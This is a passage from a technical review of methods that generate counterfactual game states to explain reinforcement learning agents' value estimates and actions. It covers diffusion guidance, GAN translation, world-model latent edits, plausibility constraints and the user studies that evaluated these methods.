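They also tested what the distance term does. Without it, the search changed the faces drastically, and some of the changes had no clear meaning. When they measured distance in pixels, neither the face nor the estimated age changed much. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences between the codes gave the best results. The edits often added glasses to make a face look older. The researchers therefore used a separate image editor to put glasses on several people, and the estimated age rose by seven years on average.

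Their results suggest that a search for a large shift in a critic's value estimate may have to alter much of the frame. A classifier's output flips as soon as an edit crosses a boundary, but a large change in a continuous estimate needs large changes to the image.

### Diffusion models guided by return

Other researchers have used diffusion models to generate whole environments or runs with a chosen level of return, but their goal was to train agents rather than to explain a critic.

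Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, generated mazes and rough terrain. They first trained a diffusion model on random environments, using 10 million for the mazes. They also trained a second network, the environment critic, to predict the distribution of returns that the current agent would get in a given environment. At each denoising step, they added the gradient of this prediction to the diffusion model's update, so that the resulting environment would be typical of the training set and likely to give the chosen return.

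When Chung and colleagues lowered the target return step by step, the mazes gained more walls and the goal moved further from the start. At the lowest setting, there was no path to the goal. The environment critic correctly predicted a low return there, but the maze reveals little about the agent because no agent could solve it. Any search for the lowest possible value may end in states like this, where failure is already certain, so a moderate target is more informative.

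Each series of mazes came from the same initial noise, which makes neighbouring mazes easier to compare. However, the objective does not limit how many walls change between them, so they are not minimal edits either. During training, the researchers guided the model towards mazes where the agent's average return was well below the best it could achieve. Agents trained this way solved 85% of unfamiliar test mazes, against 63% for agents trained on unguided mazes from the same model, so the environment critic's gradient must contain information about which mazes help the agent learn.

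Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, generate entire runs of simulated robots, as sequences of state vectors instead of frames. Each run begins from a recorded state, and the guidance lowers the return that a separate network predicts for it. They limit the strength of the guidance at every step based on a parameter α, the fraction of worst runs they want to train on. They prove, under some assumptions, that no run becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it would be without guidance, which is ten times as likely if α is 0.1.

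The KL term in the search by Rupprecht and colleagues has a similar purpose but gives no such bound, because a strong enough pull from the target can outweigh it. The bound is also only relative to the diffusion model, so if the model often generates a run that the simulator could never produce, the guided version can generate it up to ten times as often.

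## Changing a given frame through its latent code

To find out why a critic gives a particular frame its value, a researcher has to start from that frame instead of a random code. Two methods do this for Atari games, but both alter the frame so that the agent chooses a different action, and no published study appears to have used either one to change a value estimate. Counterfactual states of any kind are still rare. Saulières reviews 54 works that explain an agent's actions, and only five produce such states.

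### Editing the agent's activations

*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) introduced the older method, and Olson and colleagues published the full version in 2021. Their agent is an actor-critic network that compresses four consecutive frames into 256 activations, called u. Its last layer turns u into a probability for each action and a value estimate. The method changes u until a different action has the highest probability, then generates a matching frame.

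Drawing the frame is the hard part. When the researchers trained a generator to draw frames from u alone, it rebuilt recorded frames accurately, but the frames it drew from edited activations looked unrealistic. The full method uses four components:

- A frame encoder compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, written e.
- A generator draws a frame from e and the agent's action probabilities p.
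- A discriminator predicts p from e.
- An activation autoencoder, the method's second encoder, compresses u into a code c of 128 numbers and restores u from c.

The discriminator is used to make the generator depend on p. The generator learns by minimising the squared error between its frame and the recorded one. If e contained everything about the frame, the generator could ignore p, and changing p would not change the frame it produces. The researchers therefore train the frame encoder to maximise the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the discriminator's prediction. For six actions, entropy peaks at ln 6 = 1.79, when each action has a probability of one-sixth. The encoder then leaves out of e whatever reveals the action, so the generator has to get that information from p. Too little weight on this part of the loss makes the edits almost invisible, and too much distorts the frames.

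The activation autoencoder supplies a realistic new p. Giving the wanted action a' a probability of 1 would be simple, but the agent seldom produces such a distribution, and the resulting frame could look wrong. Instead, the search moves the code c. As in a variational autoencoder, a training penalty keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution. The search uses gradient descent to

minimise ‖c' − c‖² + ln(1 − p(a' | c')).

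Here p(a' | c') is the probability of a' after the autoencoder reconstructs the activations from c'. Raising this probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term from −0.11 to −2.30. The term keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so the search can continue well past the point where the action changes. The generator then produces the counterfactual state from the new probabilities and the original e.

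Olson and colleagues checked that an agent acting on restored activations scored as well as the original agent. They also tried the method without the activation autoencoder, raising the probability of a' by hand until it was just above that of the original action. The frames were as good as those made with the autoencoder, and the edit was small but meaningful. The picture quality therefore seems to come mainly from the frame encoder and the discriminator.

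Some generated frames were still wrong. One Seaquest frame contained two submarines, although no training frame did. The squared-error loss is a likely cause. If the submarine could be in either of two places given e and p, the frame with the lowest average error shows part of a submarine in both places.

### Two user studies with Space Invaders

To measure realism, Olson and colleagues asked 30 people with no expertise in machine learning to rate 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten images came from the game, ten from the full method, and ten from a generator without the added encoders and discriminator. The average ratings were 4.97, 4.00 and 1.93, respectively. Real frames therefore scored about one point higher than those from the full method, which is the distance between "most parts real" and "more than half real" on the scale. This difference was not statistically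 significant (p = 0.458), but that does not show that the two are equally realistic.

The other study tested whether the frames help people find a flaw. The researchers trained one agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from it, and the two had nearly equal scores. Sixty people played the game, watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was malfunctioning. They then looked at ten explanations for each agent and guessed again.

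Half of the participants saw generated frames. The other half saw the nearest neighbour from 25 million recorded frames, meaning the frame with the most similar activations in which the agent took a different action.

| Explanation | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Also named the hidden object after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

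Nobody named the hidden object before seeing the explanations, and guessing both answers at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. The paper says in one passage that the recorded frames also helped people find the flawed agent, but the number who found it fell from 19 to 14.

The recorded frames were real, but they often differed from the original in many ways, including the ship's position. The generated frames never changed the position of the flawed agent's ship, and participants could notice that. For this task, a small edit was more useful than perfect realism.

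The task also suited the method, because an object that has no effect on the agent should stay where it is in every edit. So participants could find the flaw by looking for what never changed, without knowing whether the changes they saw would alter the agent's action.

### Translating frames between groups of states

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with a single network. It built on StarGAN, an image translation system that can convert pictures from one group to another without changing the background. It grouped recorded frames by the action the agent chose, so turning a "left" frame into a "right" frame becomes an image translation problem.

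The generator G takes a frame s and a wanted action a' and returns an edited frame G(s, a'). The discriminator has two outputs. One rates how real a frame looks, and the other predicts the action the agent would choose in it. The generator minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_adv + L_cls + 10·L_rec

The adversarial loss L_adv falls when the discriminator rates the edited frame as more real. The classification loss L_cls is −ln q, where q is the probability the discriminator gives to a' in the edited frame. It is 1.61 at q = 0.2 and 0.11 at q = 0.9. The reconstruction loss L_rec translates the edited frame back to the original action and sums the differences from the original pixels:

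L_rec = ‖s − G(G(s, a'), a)‖₁

This discourages changes unrelated to the action. It may also discourage clean removals, because a generator that removes a ghost must later put it back in the same place using only the edited frame, and a faint trace would make that easier.

None of these losses includes the agent itself. The discriminator learns to imitate the agent's choices from recorded frames, so the method works with any kind of agent, but the generator can only be as good as that imitation.

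The composition of the training data also affects how often edits succeed. Huber and colleagues sampled 400,000 states per agent. They chose one action in five at random to add variety, then left out the states in which the action was random. For the Ms. Pac-Man agents, they also removed duplicates and balanced the number of frames per action. When they skipped this preparation for one agent, the success rate of the edits fell from 59% to 45%.

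### Running the agent on the edited frame

Huber and colleagues call that share "validity". They run the agent on each edited frame and count how often it chooses the wanted action. They compared their method with that of Olson and colleagues on three Ms. Pac-Man agents and the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study:

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson | Pixel values unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Pixel values unchanged, Olson |
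|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, normal rewards | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, ship hidden | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

The success rates for Olson's method are close to chance. Ms. Pac-Man had five possible actions and Space Invaders had six. If each action, including the original one, was the target equally often, a generator whose output didn't depend on the target would succeed 20% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders. Four of the five rates are within two percentage points of these figures.

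Huber and colleagues give a convincing reason. In Olson's method, the search changes the activations and the generator then draws the frame, but training does not require the agent to choose a' when it receives that frame. The result is compatible with the user study's success, because the frames could show which objects the agent ignored even when they did not change its action.

The test itself may cause some of the failures. The agents take four consecutive frames as input, but both generators produce only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times before running the agent, which removes all motion from the input. Running the agent on four copies of the original frame would show how often the loss of motion alone changes the action.

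A user study then tested whether people could work out what an agent was trying to do. It recruited 90 people online and kept 81. For each of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents, participants chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy, with one point for each correct answer. People who saw no counterfactual states averaged 0.80 out of 3, those who saw Olson's frames averaged 1.18, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL frames averaged 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the group with Olson's frames (p = 0.038).

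Exclusions may have inflated this advantage. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group, two in the Olson group and none in the group without counterfactuals. One reason was never looking at the counterfactual states, and this could not apply to people who had none. The remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may therefore have been more attentive on average.

Neither kind of frame helped people choose the better agent for scoring points or surviving. People who saw no counterfactuals were more satisfied with what they saw (3.77 out of 5) than people who saw Olson's frames (3.20). Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual artefacts.

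The translation method also works on lists of variables. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applied it to a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations and 38 features, again to change the action. The method found a counterfactual state for 99% of the tested states in under a millisecond each, but changed more than two-thirds of the features on average. Only 82% of these counterfactual states were plausible, and the rest broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. Three methods that searched through the simulator's transitions broke none of these rules, but took 35 to 191 seconds per state.

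### Aiming both methods at a value estimate

The adaptations below follow from the published formulas, and nobody appears to have tested them.

The natural way to adapt Olson's method to value estimates is to replace its action term with λ·(V̂(c') − τ)², the penalty for missing a target τ in the general formula for a counterfactual state. The agent's last layer computes the value estimate V̂(c') from the restored activations, so the search needs no new network.

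This change alone is not enough, because the generator receives only e and the action probabilities p. Suppose V̂ = 0.5·u₁ + 0.1, while the action depends only on another activation, u₂. Lowering u₁ from 1.0 to 0.4 reduces the value estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 but leaves p unchanged, so the generator gets the same inputs and draws the same frame.

The generator therefore has to receive V̂ instead of p or alongside it, and the discriminator has to predict V̂ from e. Entropy is computed from a set of probabilities, so the discriminator could predict the probability that the frame's value falls in each of several ranges. The researcher should also compare V̂ before and after the activation autoencoder reconstructs u, because Olson and colleagues checked only the agent's score.

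Blurred alternatives would probably be more common than in the original method. A low value in Seaquest may come from low oxygen or from a nearby enemy. A generator that minimises squared error would tend to average the frames that share the same e and V̂, drawing a half-empty oxygen meter and a faint enemy. An adversarial loss like the one in GANterfactual-RL would penalise such frames because they look fake.

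To apply GANterfactual-RL to a critic, the researcher would group the recorded frames by value estimate instead of by action. With five bands of equal size, for example, the first band would hold the frames with the lowest fifth of the estimates. The generator would receive the target band, and the discriminator would predict the band. Validity would be the share of edited frames whose value estimate falls in the target band. A generator whose output didn't depend on the target band would score 20% if each band were the target equally often.

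Bands are a crude measure of success. If the boundary between two bands is at 0.4, an edit that lowers V̂ from 0.41 to 0.39 counts as a success, and one that lowers it from 0.59 to 0.41 counts as a failure. Reporting the value shift avoids this problem.

A larger problem is that the generator learns what distinguishes the bands in the recorded data, which may not be what the critic responds to. In Ms. Pac-Man, frames late in a level have fewer pellets and often less reward still to come, so low-value frames tend to have few pellets. Even if the critic's low estimates come from nearby ghosts, the generator could remove pellets instead, and the discriminator would accept the result as a low-value frame. Running the critic on the edited frame would reveal the mistake. But if the generator also added a ghost, the researcher would have to undo each change separately to find out which one lowered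 the estimate.

Adding the critic to the generator's loss would raise validity. The extra term (V̂(G(s, τ)) − τ)² penalises the generator when the critic's estimate for the edited frame differs from the target τ. But it also rewards any faint pixel pattern that moves the estimate towards τ, so the method could produce adversarial examples. Only the adversarial loss and the reconstruction loss would discourage this.

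### Critics that read a world model's latent state

Some critics never receive the frame at all. Agents in the Dreamer family first learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. They then train their policy and critic on runs that the world model imagines. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, set out the parts of DreamerV3 that matter here:

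- Memory: h = f(previous h, previous z, previous action)
- Encoder: draws z given h and the current frame x
- Decoder: draws a frame given h and z

The memory h summarises earlier steps, and the latent code z describes the current frame. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) explains that the policy and the critic both take h and z as input.

The critic also trains differently from one that reads frames. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) gives the equations for an agent that trains its critic in the same way as DreamerV3. The world model imagines 15 steps, predicting z from h without a frame, and the critic learns from the imagined rewards and its own value estimates for later steps. The critic may therefore have trained on latent states that no real frame has produced.

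This design seems useful for generating counterfactual states because the agent already has a latent code z, a critic that takes z as input and, in DreamerV3, a decoder that turns z into an image. A researcher can follow the gradient of V̂ to a new z and decode it. However, the image may not show the change that altered the value estimate, because the decoder and the critic can depend on different components of z.

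Suppose a latent code has two components, k₁ and k₂. The decoder uses only k₁, and the critic returns V̂ = 0.5·k₁ + 0.4·k₂. Lowering k₂ by 1 then lowers the value estimate by 0.4 without changing the decoded frame. A search for the nearest edit that lowers V̂ by 0.41 lowers k₁ by 0.5 and k₂ by 0.4. The change in k₁ is visible and accounts for 0.25 of the drop, or 61%. The other 39% comes from k₂ and is invisible, so a viewer would attribute the whole drop to what changed in the picture.

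### Decoding and re-encoding

A researcher can test for this by turning the edited code into a frame and encoding that frame again. If the frame contains the change, the encoder should recover it. The test takes four steps:

1. The encoder turns the real frame into z, and the critic returns V̂(h, z), say 2.0.
2. The decoder redraws the frame from h and z. The encoder processes the redrawn frame with the same h, and the critic returns 1.9. This is the baseline, since the round trip alone costs 0.1.
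3. The search changes z to z', and the critic returns 1.2, a shift of 0.8.
4. The decoder draws a frame from h and z'. The encoder processes this frame with the same h, and the critic evaluates the result.

If the critic returns 1.1 in the last step, the full shift of 0.8 from the baseline of 1.9 remains. If it returns 1.8, only 0.1 remains, and the frame does not accurately show what changed the value estimate. DreamerV3's encoder samples z at random, so the researcher should average each value over many samples. No published study appears to have run this test on a critic, but Huber and colleagues' validity measure applies the same idea to actions by running the agent again on the generated frame.

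A shift can disappear without the critic being wrong, because the current frame may be unable to show a real difference, such as whether an enemy has just left the screen. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) trains world models to distinguish futures that look alike but have different values. A critic that uses such a model should give different estimates for situations that look the same but differ in value.

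The test also can't check edits to h. The encoder receives the edited h along with the new frame, so any shift caused by the edit survives automatically. To check such an edit, a researcher would have to find a whole sequence of frames and actions that leads the world model to the edited h. *VIGOR* (2026) points out that a disturbance to z in DreamerV3 also affects the next update of h, and through it the later latent states. Re-encoding one frame therefore misses any effect that builds up over several steps.

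A shift in the value estimate that survives decoding and re-encoding may still come from a faint pattern in the decoded pixels that the encoder detects but a viewer does not notice. Blurring the decoded frame slightly before re-encoding it would remove many such patterns, though it might also remove small objects. If blurring removes the shift but leaves all the objects, the picture is a poor explanation of the shift.

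Some newer agents have no decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, which learn their latent codes without reconstructing frames. A researcher would have to train a separate decoder for these two agents. Their latent codes may also lack details needed for a realistic picture, because they were not trained to reconstruct frames.

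### Reverse world models

Singh and colleagues used a DreamerV3 agent to explain actions by working backwards. A user names the action they expected, and the agent's ordinary world model predicts the state this action would have led to. A second network, the reverse world model, predicts the state that should have come before it. The researchers trained this network on the same recordings as the ordinary model, but in reverse order. Its decoder converts the predicted earlier state into a picture for the user.

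Seventy people took part in a test of the pictures, which used a version of Crafter in which an agent makes coffee from unusual ingredients. In each of four scenarios, an object had been removed, moved or blocked, and the agent had failed or wasted time. Participants had to name the object and what had happened to it, with 16 possible combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the reverse model's picture beside each snapshot.

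| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The differences are large, but the comparison does not show that a reverse model is necessary. The researchers trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that it would fail when something changed. A picture of what the agent had learned to expect would therefore look much like the original layout. Showing a third group a screenshot of the original layout would help measure how much of the benefit comes from the reverse model.

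The generated state is also not strictly a counterfactual state. The reverse model predicts a likely predecessor, and its training loss doesn't keep that state close to the current one or require the policy to choose the expected action in it. To use the model on a critic, a researcher could generate many predecessors, keep those whose value estimate is near a target and show the one closest to the current state, though this derivation is also untested.

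### Whether a latent edit lasts

An edit to a world model's latent state can immediately shift V̂ without changing the future the model predicts. In that case, the edit has changed the critic's input but not the situation the model's predictions describe. Several recent studies tested whether latent edits last, but none measured a value estimate.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used a simple simulation of two colliding discs and a world model with 192 hidden numbers. They wanted to change one disc's velocity by editing those numbers. For pairs of runs that differed only in that velocity, they recorded the difference between the model's hidden states and found that four directions were enough to capture most of it. After a single edit along these directions, the model's predictions for the next 12 steps,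 made without further input, followed the intended new path closely enough to pass their tests. The same procedure failed their tests when they used it to change a disc's position.

Larger models may be harder to edit. *RolloutFaith* (2026) applied 11 editing tools to DreamerV3 in Crafter and reported three measures of the "semantic gain" from each edit, one of them taken eight steps after the edit. Of the 33 confidence intervals, 32 include zero, and the other shows a small loss. Liu and Chen trained their model on edited trajectories as well as ordinary ones, which may partly explain their better results.

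The type of world model may also matter. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two others, IRIS and DIAMOND, in Breakout and Pong. It found that a nearly linear function can recover the game state from their hidden activations, and that changing those activations produces closely corresponding changes in the models' predictions (correlation above 0.95).

Other work uses similar terms for different purposes. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) generates new latent states to train a Dreamer-style agent that has a value function. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual world model" for a network that predicts what would have happened after a different action under the same random events. This model changes the action but keeps the starting state, so it does not produce counterfactual states.

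## Constraints that keep an edited state plausible

A counterfactual search restricts the edited state to a set P of plausible states. Rule checks, discriminators and penalties on a latent code all define such a set, but they exclude different kinds of implausible state, and each misses some.

### Four standards of plausibility

A legal state follows the rules about what a state may contain, such as the chess rule that each side has exactly one king. A reachable state can arise from a starting state through allowed actions. A likely state occurs often when a given policy plays, and a realistic state looks real to people who know the game.

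Every state that a policy visits is reachable, and every reachable state is legal, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a chess position with all eight white pawns on their starting squares and the c1 bishop on g5 is legal if the pieces are a normal set and neither king is in check. It is unreachable because the bishop can't have got past the unmoved pawns on b2 and d2, though many players would see nothing wrong with it. A position in which White has marched the king to the middle of the board in the opening is reachable, but it will almost never occur in a strong engine's games.

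Real states can also look wrong to people. Some Atari games draw certain objects only on every other frame, so a real frame may be missing an enemy that is still in the game. Huber and colleagues removed this flicker before training their generator.

Whether a state is reachable depends on where the actions start. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines reachability from the starting states used in training. In their survey of counterfactuals, Gajcin and Dusparic want a stricter requirement, that the counterfactual state be reachable from the present state. They show a chess position that an algorithm called FACE returned as one where moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. It looks much like the original position, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it from there. Putting a captured pawn back on the board also creates a position that can't be reached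 from the present one, even if it could have occurred in another game.

### What each constraint enforces

| Constraint | Standard it enforces | How to measure it | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator rules | Legal | Share of edited states that pass every rule check | Legal states that no play produces |
| Gaussian penalty on the latent code | Likely, but only roughly | Length of the code, or its KL divergence | Codes that the decoder draws badly |
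| Discriminator | Likely, and often realistic to people | Discriminator's score, or ratings by people | Broken rules that look ordinary |
| Distance to recorded states | Likely under the policy that made the recordings | Distance to the nearest recorded state | Frames that lack a small object |
| Reachability by actions | Reachable from the present state | Number of actions needed | States that the agent would avoid |

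A rule check catches only the violations its rules cover. In the bike-sharing simulator, Gajcin and colleagues checked that no station's stock, loans or shortage exceeded its capacity. All three rules apply to single stations, so a state in which half the network's bikes had vanished would pass.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, used two small grid games with different rules for what counts as a realistic state. In Stochastic GridWorld, where an agent tries to shoot a dragon, a realistic state must contain both of them and have trees and walls only in the middle column. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice, a state only needs an agent and a goal. The translation method GANterfactual-RL produced realistic states in 76% of cases in Stochastic GridWorld and 100% in Frozen Lake. The perfect score is probably due more to Frozen Lake's looser rules than to the method, because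 the method's states in that game received the worst possible average score for reachability.

The discriminator in GANterfactual-RL learns from recorded states, so it enforces likelihood and only those rules it has learned from examples. In the dragon game, about a quarter of the generated states broke a rule even with the discriminator. For an agent trained for only a tenth of the time, more than half did. The researchers had expected difficulties with this agent because a poorly trained agent chooses partly at random, which blurs the differences between the groups of states the method has to learn. They also note that the method was designed for images.

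The distance to the nearest recorded state can be misleading when the state is an image. Rupprecht and colleagues point out that the background dominates pixel distances, so a frame without a ball can be very close to a recorded frame with one. To set a limit on this distance, a researcher can measure how far newly recorded frames are from the older recordings and reject edited frames that are much further away.

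A diffusion model can also serve as the constraint. *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses the gradient of a predictor to push an image towards another class while a pretrained diffusion model removes the noise. A stronger push weakens the constraint. In idealised form, this kind of guidance weights images by p(x)·p(y|x)^g, where p(x) is the diffusion model's probability for image x, p(y|x) is the predictor's probability for the wanted class y, and g is the strength of the push. Suppose image A is 1,000 times as likely as image B under the diffusion model, but the predictor gives the wanted class a probability of 0.01 for A and 0.99 for B. At g = 1, A is still favoured by a factor of about 10. At g = 2, B is favoured by about the same factor, so the diffusion model no longer keeps out the unlikely image.

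### Typical codes and the most probable code

A Gaussian penalty has a less obvious weakness. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator with codes of 100 numbers, and the training pushes these codes towards a standard Gaussian. Most draws of a single number from this distribution are close to 0, its most probable value, but a typical code of 100 numbers is far from the most probable code, which is all zeros.

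The probability density of a code c is proportional to exp(−‖c‖²/2), where ‖c‖ is the length of the code. The density is highest at c = 0 and lower by a factor of e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) at length 10. Yet random draws almost never land near zero. Each of the 100 squared coordinates averages 1, so the squared length averages 100, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. About 95% of draws have a length between 8.6 and 11.4, and the chance of a length below 5 is about 1 in 10¹⁵.

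This is because there is far more space at greater distances from zero. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹, so the probability of a length near r is proportional to r⁹⁹·exp(−r²/2), which peaks at √99, or about 9.95. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60.

Suppose a researcher starts from a recorded frame whose code has norm 10 and adds the penalty ‖c'‖²/2 to keep the edited code c' probable. Halving every coordinate lowers the penalty from 50 to 12.5. The penalty therefore pushes the search toward codes of norm 5, on which the decoder has had almost no training. The edited frame may then be blurred or lack detail, and this loss of quality, rather than the intended edit, may cause part of the value shift.

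The KL term in the original search avoids part of the problem because it applies to a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. When this term is at its minimum, the means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1, so the decoder still receives random codes of length about 10. The pull towards zero becomes a problem when a researcher drops the noise and decodes only the means, as in the adaptation to counterfactual states described earlier.

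A penalty of (‖c'‖ − 10)² would keep the edited code near the typical length, but a code of that length can still be implausible. For example, a Gaussian would practically never produce a code with 10 in one coordinate and 0 in the other 99. The codes of real frames may not follow the Gaussian closely, since the KL term had a weight of only 0.0001 in the generator's training. It is safer to keep that adaptation's penalty on distance from the original code and to compare the edited code with the codes of other recorded frames.

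### How generators produce misleading states

A generator can satisfy its training losses and still mislead a researcher. The simplest failure is dropping a small but important object, such as the ball in Pong. If a researcher tries to move a paddle and the generator also drops the ball, the result resembles the pause between two points. The critic may return an estimate suited to that pause, and the researcher would then attribute the whole shift to the paddle. Saulières shows a more obvious case, in which a frame generated with the method of Olson and colleagues is supposed to show when the agent would move left in Ms. Pac-Man, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

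Motion creates another problem. Many agents receive the last four frames together, and each frame may be realistic while the sequence is impossible. Suppose a ball moves 2 pixels per frame and its horizontal positions are 40, 42, 44 and 46. Moving it 20 pixels in only the latest frame gives 40, 42, 44 and 66, so the ball appears to jump 22 pixels. Copying the edited frame four times, as Huber and colleagues did, gives 66, 66, 66 and 66, so the ball appears to stand still. Moving the ball 20 pixels in all four frames gives 60, 62, 64 and 66, which keeps its speed. For the driving simulator, Rupprecht and colleagues generated the whole sequence of frames at once, so their generator could learn how objects move, though none of its losses measured the motion separately.

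A generator trained on the agent's own play also has little basis for drawing states the agent never encounters. Huber and colleagues added random actions because agents often repeat a few successful routes, but this increased variety only to a limited extent for at least one agent. They sampled 400,000 states for each Ms. Pac-Man agent. After cleaning, 277,045 remained for the agent rewarded for power pills, but only 40,580 for the agent rewarded for survival.

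Random actions mostly add states close to the usual route. If an agent acts at random one time in five and has five actions to choose from, the chance that it takes a particular action it would not otherwise choose is 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 per step. If a state requires five such actions in a row, the chance of taking all five is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. A data set of 400,000 states would probably contain no example. Pedestrians could be missing from the driving simulator for the same reason.

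Rupprecht and colleagues train their generator with an agreement loss, which penalises reconstructions that change the agent's outputs. This loss can hide the agent's own errors. Suppose a harmless speck in the sky lowers a critic's estimate by 1. Adding a speck to a reconstruction then raises the loss, so the generator learns to avoid drawing specks. A later search through this generator is unlikely to find the critic's flaw, even if specks sometimes occur in the game.

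The agreement loss can also hide errors in the picture. Suppose the critic returns 2.0 for a real frame and 1.5 for a blurred reconstruction. The loss is the squared difference, 0.25, and the generator can reduce it to zero either by restoring the missing detail or by adding a faint pattern that raises the estimate by 0.5. A second critic with different starting weights would help distinguish these cases, because it may respond to the restored detail but is less likely to respond to a pattern fitted to the first critic. Comparing the results with those of a generator trained without the agreement loss would show what that loss has suppressed.

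### Counterfactual properties for sequential decisions

The usual standards for counterfactuals come from models that make a single prediction. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic revised seven of these properties for agents whose states follow one another in time:

| Property | Usual meaning | Revision for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The output changes as wanted | The output can be an action, a plan or a whole policy |
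| Proximity | The features stay similar | The states should also be close in time |
| Actionability | Certain features must stay fixed | The environment's own rules also fix features, such as a goal's position |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Changing a goal may cost more than changing a feature |
| Data manifold closeness | The result resembles the training data | "Realistic" needs a new definition, since there is no ready-made data set |
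| Causality | Related features change together | Using the environment's actions preserves these relations |
| Recourse | A series of steps leads to the result | The steps must be actions the environment allows |

For a critic, validity would mean that V̂(s') is close to the target τ. Actionability matters less, because a researcher may learn a lot from moving a goal that no player could move.

The survey suggests running the agent's policy and using the recorded states in place of the missing data set. Realism then means likelihood under that policy. The survey also notes that if the counterfactual involves a different goal, the recordings are unlikely to contain a suitable state, because the agent was pursuing its own goal when they were made.

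### Searching through the agent's actions

RACCER enforces reachability by applying actions to the present state until it finds a counterfactual state. It was designed to change the agent's action, not its value estimate. The program builds a tree of possible futures with the simulator, using the same kind of search as Go programs to choose which branch to extend. It scores each sequence of actions with the sum of three numbers, all between 0 and 1:

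L = R + F + S

R is the rescaled number of actions. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose all of these actions. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the wanted action at the end, estimated from 10 simulations because the games are partly random. After 300 rounds of search, the program discards states where the agent doesn't choose the wanted action and returns the remaining state with the lowest L.

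Suppose R is the number of actions divided by a limit of 20. In one two-action sequence, the agent would choose the actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the sequence succeeds in 8 of 10 simulations. Its score is 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.85. A single action that always succeeds but that the agent would choose with a probability of 0.1 scores 0.05 + 0.90 + 0 = 0.95. The search selects the longer sequence, which has the lower score because it fits the agent's usual behaviour better.

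The comparison with GANterfactual-RL used fully trained DQN agents:

| Measure | Dragon game, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a state | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Realistic under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent chose the wanted action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Features changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |
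| Reachability score (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

RACCER scores 100% in two rows by design, because it takes its states from the simulator and discards those with the wrong action. To score reachability, the researchers searched for each GANterfactual-RL state in a tree of limited depth and gave it the worst score, 1, if they did not find it. A score near 1 therefore means that the search rarely found these states, but they may still be reachable.

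RACCER's main drawback is that it often returns nothing. It failed in 123 of 500 cases in the dragon game, but in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never choose the desired action. The other 43 failures, or 8.6% of all cases, were avoidable. In Frozen Lake, avoidable failures occurred in 5 of 400 cases, or 1.25%. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to the bike simulator before using RACCER there.

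In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's reachable states predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's states (p = 0.0185). They were no better at choosing the right agent for a given preference. The researchers filtered the test material for realism, so rule-breaking states probably don't explain the five-point gap. Reachability could explain it, but so could the fact that every RACCER state changed the agent's action.

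Nobody appears to have used this kind of search on a critic. The obvious adaptation is to keep states whose value estimate is near τ, but value also rises as the reward gets closer. In the diving game, the true value was 0.486 three strokes from the boat and 0.54 one stroke later, with the same odds of success. A search for a slightly higher value could therefore return the next state of an ordinary run, which would explain very little.

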